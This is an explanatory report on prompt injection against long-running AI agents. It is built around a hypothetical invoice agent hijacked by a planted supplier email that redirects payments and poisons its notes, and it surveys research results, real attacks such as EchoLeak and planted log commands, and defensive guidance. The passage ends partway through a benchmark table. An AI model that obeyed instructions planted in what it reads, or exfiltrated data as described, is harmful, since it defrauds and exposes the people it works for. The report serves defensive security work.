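# Securing AI agents that work for hours on human jobs: intrusion, prompt injection and how well defences hold

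## How a long-running agent works and how planted text can redirect it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies use agents to maintain software, process invoices and handle mail. These jobs would take a person hours or days, and agents do much of the work unsupervised. To do it, an agent needs access, such as a mailbox password or the right to draft a payment. It also has to read a lot of text, some of it written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions where the agent will read them, and the agent uses its own access to carry them out. Researchers have known of this weakness since 2022, and developers have reduced it but not eliminated it. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

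### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email. The software around it, the harness, does those things on its behalf. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the working environment and the user's goal.
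2. The model receives the prompt and returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something, such as run a command or read a file.
3. If the model returned a tool call, the harness executes it, within whatever permissions the operator has set, and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the lengthened prompt back to the model, which chooses again with the new information in front of it.
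5. The cycle stops when the model produces a message without a tool call.

Codex resends the whole history on every pass, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A web page the agent opened on the tenth pass is still in the input on the ninetieth and can still affect what the model does.

The history cannot grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments encoded as integers) that it can handle in a single call. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request and can exhaust the window before the job is done. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the usual ways to work around this limit. In compaction, the model summarises the conversation when the window is nearly full, and the harness starts a fresh window from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming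 agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs in the summary, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. An agent can also write notes to a file outside the window and read them back later, or hand part of the job to a sub-agent, which may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

These techniques make jobs of several hours possible. They also mean that, late in a run, the agent works largely from text that a model wrote earlier, based on whatever it had read by then.

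### Two emails

Suppose a company has an invoice agent that reads 400 supplier emails a night in its accounts mailbox. The agent can open emails and attachments, look up orders, edit supplier records, draft payments and write to a notes file. The harness holds the passwords for the mailbox and the accounting system. The finance manager has told the agent to prepare a payment for each of tonight's invoices that matches an order.

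Email 118 comes from a paper merchant, with an invoice for £1,240. The model calls a tool to open the attachment, and the harness appends the text. The next tool call looks up the order number. The accounting system returns an order for the same amount, along with the bank account the company has paid before. The model then calls a tool to draft the payment, receives a confirmation, adds "118 done" to its notes and moves on. The email took five or six passes through the loop.

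Email 119 also has an invoice and a valid order number, but below them is a paragraph that somebody wrote for the agent. It claims that the company has approved a change of bank details and tells automated assistants to update the supplier's record before preparing the payment.

Attackers do write this way. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It posed as a follow-up to a meeting, listed plausible office chores, and stated that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to an outside address. In tests on ChatGPT, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. Attackers can also hide the text from people. In an example from Anthropic, a vendor's email contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent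 to forward confidential messages before it drafts the replies the user wanted.

The harness appends email 119 to the prompt exactly as it appended email 118. The model must now choose its next tool call based on an input that contains both the finance manager's goal and a stranger's paragraph. It may treat the paragraph as a fact about what the supplier wrote, and draft the payment to the account on file. If it instead acts on the paragraph, it has been hijacked, and it issues one tool call to change the bank details and another to draft a payment to the new account. The harness executes both calls because the agent has permission to make them. Nobody has stolen a password, every program has worked as designed, and the log shows a series of valid requests. If the agent also records in its notes that the supplier has changed banks, the attacker has achieved memory poisoning, and the false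 entry can influence later steps that night or the agent's work on later nights.

A fraudulent email is an injection only if it plants an instruction that changes the agent's task. A forged invoice for goods that never arrived gives the agent false data, as it would a clerk, but leaves the task unchanged. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, and attackers benefit from keeping them that way. OpenAI observes that when an injection is written as a plausible business message, detecting it is the same problem as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs to decide.

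### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The standard definitions of prompt injection depend on who the attacker is. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the attacker in a direct prompt injection is the system's primary user, who types instructions that override those of the application's developer. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation and instead controls something the model will take in, such as a web page, a document or an email. Email 119 is an example of indirect injection. Usage varies, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only when a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model.

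Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get past a model's own safety restrictions, for instance to obtain instructions its developer trained it to withhold. NIST classifies it as a direct attack. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about the subject since 2022, objects to treating "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" as synonyms (Willison, 2024). By his definitions, which the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has combined trusted and untrusted text.

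An indirect injection makes the user the victim, whereas a successful jailbreak gives the user what they wanted. A good record of refusing harmful requests is weak evidence that an agent will resist injection, because the planted request may not look harmful. For example, changing a supplier's bank details is ordinary office work, and the request in email 119 is wrong only because of who made it.

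In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation when the sentence to be translated told it to do something else, even if the prompt warned of such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, identified this as a security flaw and proposed the name "prompt injection". Within days, Twitter users were making a recruitment company's bot post absurd threats. In these cases the attackers gave the model instructions directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and showed that text on a web page, invisible to human visitors, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They also foresaw much of the present problem, including injections that spread like a worm between mailboxes through email assistants, and injections that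 persist between sessions because they are copied into memory.

### Why the flaw persists

The model receives everything in the prompt as one sequence of tokens. The finance manager's goal, the developer's rules and the supplier's email come from different sources, but the sequence has no separate channel for recording this, so developers add labels. Codex, for example, gives each item in its initial prompt a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. These labels are also part of the sequence. The model is trained to give them weight, but no mechanism forces it to, so it can follow the wrong party when it encounters wording that its training did not cover.

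*ASIDE* (2025) measures this tendency with a test of 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. Each prompt has an instruction part and a data part, and the experimenters insert an unrelated instruction into one or the other. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part but ignores it in the data part.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how role labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to read the role from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to text from 200 real conversations, with the users' words labelled as tool output, which is where a planted instruction would appear. Across four models, the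 classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" no more than 20 per cent, so text that sounded like a user registered as user text despite its label.

The same confusion predicted successful attacks. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to have an agent upload a secret file, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2 per cent where the command registered least strongly as the user's to 70 per cent where it registered most strongly. This is a correlation, and the surrounding text may also have affected the model in other ways. A second experiment comes closer to showing a cause. The researchers planted passages that imitated a model's own reasoning, then reworded them to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument. Success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The classifier results come from models of 20 to 120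 billion parameters, and it is still unclear how well the largest current models distinguish source from style.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have dealt with a similar flaw before, called SQL injection. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and some programs build each command by pasting a visitor's entry into a template. If the entry contains a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the database can run the rest as a command, so someone typing into a name field can delete a table. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder and the visitor's entry separately, as a value, so the database never runs any part of the entry as a command.

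Willison at first hoped that prompt injection could be fixed the way SQL injection was, with one field for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had both fields, but instructions in the data field still worked on it. By April 2023 he thought a true equivalent of the SQL fix was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models. SQL injection is a mistake that programmers can correct because SQL has a formal grammar, whereas English has no grammar that marks a sentence as data.

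Agents are also hard to secure because their work can require them to act on instructions in untrusted content. The invoice agent, for example, is supposed to act, within limits, on a request such as "Please pay within 14 days to the account below", and it would be useless if it ignored every request in its mail.

NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The two positions are compatible. NIST is describing the cause of the flaw, while David C is worried that engineers who think of SQL will expect a complete fix and may deploy a system because they are relying on one. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on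 behalf of someone who lacks them. On this view the task is to limit what a confused agent can do, and to keep language models out of jobs where the remaining risk is intolerable. Partial protection is worth less than it sounds, as Willison argued in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), because an attacker facing a defence that works 99 per cent of the time will look for the 1 per cent of cases where it fails. Some newer designs do enforce a separation between instructions and data, using software outside the model.

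### Hijacking the model and penetrating the software

An attacker hijacks an agent by influencing the model's choices, as the sender of email 119 did without breaking into the invoice agent's systems. Penetration is unauthorised entry to the agent's systems, accounts or data by any route, and it need not involve the model. For example, a thief who guesses the password to the accounts mailbox has penetrated the agent's systems without hijacking the agent.

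Hijacking an agent and penetrating its systems can each lead to the other. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how a hijack could lead to penetration. In an early design of the company's hosted agent service, the code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An injection only had to get the model to read its own environment to find the access tokens. An attacker could then use the tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions and assign work to them. Anthropic describes this as a weakness of the design and reports no theft. It has since moved the tokens to where the model's code cannot reach them.

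An intruder can also redirect an agent by editing the files it trusts. Codex gathers standing instructions from several places and inserts them into the prompt under the user's role. An intruder who can edit one of those sources doesn't need to disguise a command as the user's, because the harness will label it that way. If the invoice agent keeps its payment rules in such a file, changing one line could redirect every payment it makes that night, and a security test that used only hostile emails would not cover this attack.

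## Drawing up the threat profile: entry points, attackers and recorded attacks

Testers can easily overlook something like the invoice agent's payment-rules file unless somebody has first listed everything the agent reads. A threat profile is that list, extended to cover what an attacker could reach through the agent and who would want to. An operator can draw one up in four steps:

1. List everything that enters the context window, and next to each item write down who can put text there. Include people who do so indirectly, such as a supplier whose delivery note a clerk copies into the order record.
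2. List the secrets and private data within the agent's reach. A password that the harness holds belongs on the list even though the model never sees it, because the agent can use the access it gives.
3. List what the agent can change and what it can send out, going by its permissions and not by its job description. The finance manager only wants payments prepared, but the invoice agent is also able to rewrite a supplier's bank details.
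4. Name the people who would gain from misusing that access, and note which items on the first list they can already write to.

The log of a real run is a better starting point than the vendor's description, because it contains the text the harness passed to the model. The table shows the result for the invoice agent. It also covers, in less detail, a coding agent that maintains a company's software and a browser agent that runs errands in its user's web accounts.

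| | Invoice agent | Coding agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that outsiders can write | Subject lines, bodies and signatures of emails; attachments and their file names; supplier wording that staff have copied into order records | Bug reports, contributed code and its comments, package documentation, error logs | Every page it opens, including adverts, reviews and text the browser does not display |
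| Text that staff can write, or an intruder with staff access | Order records, the payment-rules file, the nightly goal | Instruction files and build scripts in the project | The user's documents and calendar |
| Text the agent wrote earlier | The notes file; summaries from earlier in the night | Task notes, summaries | Saved memories, summaries |
| Secrets and private data | Access to the mailbox and accounting system; suppliers' bank details, prices and order history | Source code, repository tokens, cloud keys | Logged-in sessions, private messages, stored payment cards |
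| What it can change or send | Supplier records, including bank details; draft payments; its own notes. It has no tool for sending email | Files, commands on its machine, code that other people will install, network requests | Forms, messages, purchases, requests to any web address |
| Who would gain | Fraudsters diverting payments; suppliers wanting to be paid twice; competitors after prices; dishonest employees | Thieves of keys; attackers who want to reach the software's users | Account thieves; sellers seeking promotion; site owners who want automated visitors to leave |

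Comparing the rows shows that anyone who knows the mailbox address can email the invoice agent, and that a fraudster could profit if the agent changed a supplier's bank details. Email 119 used this route. The company cannot stop strangers from emailing the agent, so it is easier to block the route by removing the agent's permission to edit supplier records.

### Entry points that are easy to miss

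Error logs are a less obvious place for planted text than emails or web pages. When a program fails, it usually writes a message to a log, and the message often includes what the user typed. Anybody who can make the program fail can therefore write to the log, even without an account on the company's cloud systems.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested what happens when a debugging agent reads such a log. Shah wrote 32 log entries and error reports that contained a planted command, and ten harmless ones for comparison. The more convincing entries looked like repair advice and cited an invented company procedure. Eight models read each entry five times, and the test harness recorded the commands they issued without running them. When the prompt invited the agent to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in just over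 half and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the prompt told the agent to report its findings without fixing anything, Llama's rate fell to 30 per cent and every other model's was below 2 per cent.

Llama also issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials on the harmless entries, so an agent with these permissions can do damage with no attacker involved. Sonnet detected most of the attacks and never issued a planted command, but in 19 per cent of the trials it issued a different dangerous command after reading the planted text. Microsoft's security filter detected one of the 32 entries and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text outside a log.

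Shah's harness accepted any command. Shah therefore regards the results as an upper bound on the damage for the many companies that restrict their agents more tightly. But a determined attacker would revise the entries against each model, which Shah did not do. The invoice agent has the same kind of entry point if the accounting system's error messages quote a supplier's text back to it.

Attackers can also plant instructions in meeting invitations and file names. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes a criminal tool that generates invitations with an instruction hidden in the agenda. The mail program can add the invitation to the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings then reads the instruction. With attachments, the sender chooses the file name, and a tool that lists attachments puts that name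 into the prompt before the agent has opened anything.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on public websites, about 70 per cent of them in places that a browser does not display. Just over half were in HTTP headers, the technical fields that a server sends ahead of a page, and several hundred were in comments within the page's code. An agent sees these headers and comments if its harness passes on the server's full response, but not if the harness reduces each page to its displayed text.

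A coding agent reads the comments in every file it opens, including files from packages that strangers wrote. Many coding agents also load a file called AGENTS.md, in which a project's developers leave instructions for them. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described this file as an entry point for attackers. If an agent downloads a stranger's project, the download may include the stranger's AGENTS.md, which the harness may then load as standing instructions.

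### Two screening rules

Two published rules of thumb each reduce the profile to three yes-or-no questions. In one of these, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. An attacker can plant an instruction for such an agent to look up the private data and send it out, but this theft fails if any of the three is missing.

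The invoice agent clearly has access to private data and exposure to untrusted content, but it is doubtful that it can communicate externally. It cannot send email or open web pages. Provided the harness loads no remote images when it opens an attachment, the only thing that leaves the company is a payment, whose reference field could carry a few characters to an attacker's bank statement. An operator might reasonably decide that this channel is negligible and pass the agent. Email 119 would still divert the money, because its sender wants a record changed and needs no data back. Willison's rule tests for data theft and does not cover the harm an attacker can do by altering data.

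Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, covers alteration as well. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state, meaning anything that lasts, such as a record or a file, or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by some other reliable check. The invoice agent has all three, so it should not prepare 400 suppliers' payments a night without that supervision.

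Suppose the company then removes the agent's ability to change anything. The agent now reads the invoices, looks up the orders and gives a clerk a list of payments to enter by hand. This satisfies the Rule of Two, but email 119 can still lead the agent to state on the list that the company has confirmed the supplier's new bank details. A clerk who relies on the list will send the money to the attacker. Meta acknowledged that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers and classed this among the less serious results of prompt injection, but in an accounts department it can cost as much as a direct hijack.

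An operator can also appear to satisfy the rule by splitting the work, because the rule applies to one session at a time. One session might read the emails and take notes, and another, with an empty context window, might draft payments from the notes. The second session appears to have only two of the properties, but the notes can contain text planted by a supplier, so the operator has to count them as untrustworthy input. An agent that fails either rule needs a redesign or a supervisor, but passing both is only a weak reason to approve it.

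### What researchers have demonstrated

Most of the well-known attacks on agents are demonstrations by security researchers. One is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025 and Shah cites as a case of email injection against a production system. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. The attacker sent one email, and the recipient did not have to click anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email as background, followed its instructions and put private data in the web address of an image. The recipient's browser then requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

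The security company PromptArmor demonstrated a similar attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Willison reports that the researchers hid instructions in tiny type in an online software integration guide. The agent read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by having a browser sub-agent visit a malicious site. This attack and EchoLeak both need the full lethal trifecta, so preventing the agent from sending data out would have stopped either one.

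Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported four attacks that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, which starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. The agent did not check that the click came from the user, so another browser extension could forge one with six lines of code and have the agent read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who had allowed the agent to act without asking.

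All four attacks, including one on an agent's memory, exploit an agent's access. Constantin's headline, which attributes them to the same flaw, is true only in that broad sense. The forged click required no planted text and would have worked on a model immune to prompt injection. A missing check in a browser extension and a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email belong on separate lines of a threat profile because they need different fixes.

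Demonstrations are good evidence that an attack route exists but poor evidence of how often anyone uses it, because the researchers choose the target and conditions, and the vendor has often fixed the flaw before publication.

### What attackers have done

Attackers have also used planted text against AI systems in everyday use, including filters in several recorded cases. In May 2026 the security company Check Point described phishing campaigns whose emails contained invisible text intended to get them past AI-powered spam filters. Proofpoint recounts a case from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* in which a scam page contained hidden instructions telling AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. These attackers needed the AI only to give a wrong verdict. The invoice agent also gives a verdict each time it decides whether an invoice matches an order.

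Other attackers have tried to make agents spend money or destroy data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In 2025 an intruder inserted a destructive prompt into an extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. According to Shah, the prompt instructed the AI to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. Amazon distributed the altered extension to customers, but said that a syntax error had kept the prompt from running. This attacker tampered with the software supply chain instead of relying on the agent to find the text by itself.

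Respectable companies have also planted text. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). It had sent the prompts as an anti-abuse measure. An operator who listed only criminals as possible attackers would not have anticipated this from a cloud provider.

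The security vendor Darktrace reported only a handful of confirmed victims as of May 2026 in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026). Proofpoint speculates that this is because criminals do well enough by deceiving people and have had little incentive to change their methods.

That may be changing. In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive reported that underground forums were offering injection tools for $150 a month. Its source, Proofpoint, had found subscriptions starting at about that price for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. The article describes AI systems as accepting and executing the hidden commands, but Proofpoint was more cautious. One tool generated a PDF with an instruction to send out all the user's spreadsheets, but placed it in a part of the file that an agent might not process, and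 the researchers thought it debatable whether this would work. They called the techniques experimental and had not seen criminals use hidden text in email regularly or on a large scale. In November, Underhill (2026) likewise wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established that the attacks were in wide use.

One diverted payment the size of the invoice in email 118 would pay for most of a year's subscription.

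### What the published counts measure

Three organisations' figures often appear as evidence that prompt injection is spreading, or that it is still rare. Each of them counted something different.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for familiar injection phrases. Its researchers had the company's Gemini model classify the matches, then checked the results by hand. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the scale of the increase is unclear. Much of what the researchers found was pranks, attempts at search-engine promotion and requests that AI systems stay away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these attempts were crude, and the researchers did not see significant use of the more advanced methods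 that security researchers had already published. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered this study and one by the security company Forcepoint, and described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. Google concluded that attackers were experimenting, and expected the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

The study by Khodayari and colleagues is more useful for estimating how common planted instructions are. In 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, they confirmed such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed four-fifths of these instructions themselves. Across all the researchers' sources, 8,894 instructions were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish, 4,093 to keep content or personal information from being reused, and 3,096 to expose automated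 visitors. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and nine of those were meant only to extract the AI system's own instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing planted instructions. The highest rate of compliance with those instructions was 8 per cent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was about 1 per cent or less.

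Neither study gives much reason to think the invoice agent is safe. Both began by searching for known phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions. That search would miss an injection written as an ordinary business message, like email 119. Both studies also examined public web pages, where an injection reaches whichever AI happens to read the page. Someone who sends an email chooses the target company and may know what software it uses.

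The largest increase is in Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), where detections of longer malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1 per cent of all prompts the company observed in May. The report treats length as a sign of indirect injection, since text planted in documents or aimed at agents tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat, but a user can also paste in a long jailbreak. Check Point's researchers wrote that the pattern "suggests" indirect injection is becoming more relevant in practice. In its press release, the company went further on the basis of the same figure, calling the rise consistent with indirect injection becoming a routine attack path. The figure covers only three months of traffic seen by one vendor.

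A detection means that a filter or a search recognised a suspicious piece of text. The text does harm only if an agent reads it and acts on it, the agent's permissions allow the action, and any later check fails. A fivefold rise in detections therefore does not show how many agents attackers hijacked. It may mean that more people are attempting attacks, that the filter has improved, or that it covers different customers.

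Counts can also be too low because filters cannot count attacks they fail to recognise. Shah's planted log entries got past filters that recognised the same text on its own. A successful hijack leaves a log of valid requests, so a company that has paid a fraudster may blame the loss on a clerk's mistake. The small number of confirmed victims could mean that few attacks succeed or that few successful attacks are detected. An operator cannot calculate the risk to a particular agent from any of these figures. It is safer to assume that somebody will eventually send the invoice agent a malicious email, and to work out what that email could achieve.

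### The advice of the national security agencies

On 30 April 2026 the US National Security Agency announced guidance that it had written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and one agency each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, 2026). In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all, since simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process may carry less risk than automating it.

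One of their scenarios closely resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the logs look legitimate. The scenario is a reason to revise the threat profile whenever the agent gains a tool or a permission, or another system starts to depend on it.

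For drawing up the profile, the agencies point to two public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, one from the OWASP GenAI Security Project and the other, ATLAS, from MITRE. They then recommend a long series of controls, several of which bear directly on the table:

- Give the agent the least access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job is finished.
- Check its authority at each request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system granted at start-up and never reconsidered.
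- Require a person's approval before any high-impact action, and let the system's designers or operators decide which actions qualify. The agent should not make that decision.
- Begin with little access and autonomy, and extend them only as continued evaluation supports it.
- Keep the agent from writing to its own logs.

The scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies give no measurements of how much each control reduces risk. They acknowledge that methods for evaluating agent security are still immature and may miss critical problems. The guidance is therefore best read as the judgement of experienced defenders.

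On a strict reading, the agencies' advice rules out the invoice agent in its present form, because suppliers' bank details are sensitive and a payment to a fraudster is hard to recover. Yet the agencies also explain how to control high-impact actions, which suggests that they expect organisations to give agents such work anyway. A company that wanted to stay close to the advice could limit the agent to matching invoices to orders and drafting payments to accounts already on file. The harness would block any attempt to edit a supplier record, and a member of staff would handle each change of bank details by telephoning the supplier on a number the company already had. Email 119 might still put a false entry in the agent's notes, but it could no longer get the agent to draft a payment to a new account.

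## What changes when the job runs for hours

A long job gives attackers more chances to reach an agent and gives planted text more time to take effect, usually while nobody is watching. The invoice agent rereads its notes throughout the night and starts the next night with the same file, so a false note can mislead it repeatedly. An assistant that forgot everything after answering one question would never reread the note.

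Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, suggest three causes of this vulnerability. As the context window fills, the model attends less to the details that matter for security. The agent looks at one step at a time, but an attacker's intent may be visible only across the whole run. Most safety training also uses short exchanges, and it may not carry over to long ones. These are plausible explanations more than measured effects. They are the premises of a defence the researchers built, which keeps a separate security record of the run.

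### More hostile encounters

The simplest effect of a longer job is that the agent reads more text from strangers. Suppose each hostile email has a probability *p* of hijacking the agent, so the agent resists it with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that the result of one email tells you nothing about the next, the agent resists *n* hostile emails in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one hijack is therefore:

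1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody has measured either number for the invoice agent, so the inputs here are assumptions. If 4 of the 400 emails each night are hostile and the agent works 250 nights a year, it receives 1,000 hostile emails a year.

| Assumed chance that one hostile email succeeds | At least one hijack in a night | At least one hijack in 250 nights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 39% |
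| 0.001% | 0.004% | 1% |

An agent that resists 99.5 per cent of attacks is probably secure on any given night, but on these assumptions the chance that it has been hijacked at least once passes 50 per cent by the 35th night. To bring the yearly risk down to 1 per cent, the company would need an agent that fails about once in 100,000 hostile emails.

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*. A mail filter that removed nine out of ten hostile emails would therefore help about as much as making the model ten times harder to hijack, provided the emails that got through were no more dangerous than the ones it caught. That assumption favours the filter, because a skilled attacker writes emails to get past filters.

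Splitting the night into eight sessions, each starting with an empty context window, would not change the calculation, because the agent would still read the same 400 emails. But it would limit how long a planted paragraph stayed in the context window, as long as the agent did not copy it into the notes.

### When attempts are not independent

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that has since been superseded, contains figures that can be used to test the independence assumption. Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. When Shade had 200 attempts at each goal, it succeeded at least once for 78.6 per cent of them.

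If the attempts had been independent, Shade would have reached 78.6 per cent after only eight of them and almost exactly 100 per cent after 200. Shade also revised its attacks as it went, which should have made later attempts more successful. The most likely explanation for the shortfall is that the goals differed in difficulty, so that Shade achieved some quickly but had still not achieved others after 200 attempts. A later version of the test used 14 scenarios, and 78.6 per cent is 11 out of 14, so Shade probably never succeeded in the other three.

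The later results, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, show the same clustering. Shade made 200 attempts in each of the 14 scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5, 2.5 per cent of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 99 per cent of the scenarios, but Shade broke only six of the 14. Against Claude Opus 5 with thinking on, it succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. If successes fell at random across the scenarios, the chance of all five landing in the same one would be about 1 in 38,000.

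Suppose ten companies each run an invoice agent. At one company, each hostile email has a 5 per cent chance of hijacking the agent, perhaps because of a badly worded payment rule, while the other nine agents never fail. The vulnerable company has a 94 per cent chance of a hijack within a fortnight and can expect about 50 in a year. The average across all ten is still 0.5 per cent per email, so the formula would wrongly give every company a 99 per cent chance of a hijack within the year.

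The formula can therefore overstate how many companies will suffer a hijack and understate how often it will happen to those that do. An operator who knows only the average cannot tell whether the company's agent is strong or weak. Months without a hijack are some evidence of a strong agent, but only if hostile emails arrived and someone would have noticed a successful attack. That evidence also goes out of date when the company changes the model or an attacker invents a new technique.

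Companies that use the same model may also share its weaknesses. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. An attacker who finds wording that works will reuse it, so a first success makes the next more likely.

None of these percentages can be used as *p* for the invoice agent. In a coding version of the February test, Shade failed in every attempt against the same model, Opus 4.6, so the success rate depends heavily on the task and its surroundings. Anthropic also expects lower rates in real deployments, because Shade was optimised against Claude and the test guaranteed that the model could find the planted text. With Anthropic's added safeguards, the February figures fell to 9.7 per cent for one attempt and 57.1 per cent for 200.

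### Attacks that build up over several steps

The formula treats every hostile email as a separate attempt, but an attacker can also spread one attack across several emails. Suppose one email tells the invoice agent that two suppliers have merged. A second, a few nights later, asks it to update the merged firm's paperwork, and a third supplies an account number. A filter that examined each email on its own would classify all three as ordinary supplier correspondence.

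Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, built a benchmark for attacks of this kind, with 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments, including workplaces and an online shop. It covers five types of attack:

- In intent hijacking, a malicious user persuades the agent over several messages to do something it would refuse if asked directly.
- In tool chaining, a malicious user breaks a forbidden task into tool calls that each look harmless.
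- In task injection, an outsider plants text in several things the agent reads, adding plausible intermediate steps that lead from the user's task to the attacker's.
- In objective drifting, an outsider plants repeated small suggestions that gradually change what the agent is trying to achieve.
- In memory poisoning, an outsider gets false information into the agent's stored memory, where it affects a later task.

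A planning model devised each attack, a second model wrote the hostile text and revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, and a third judged whether the attack had worked. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each of six models. For comparison, it also includes a one-shot injection, a fixed message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first.

| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning | Task injection | One-shot injection |
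|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 92.2 | 48.0 | 93.1 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 34.6 | 86.8 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 63.3 | 79.9 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 73.7 | 51.3 | 21.5 | 2.1 |
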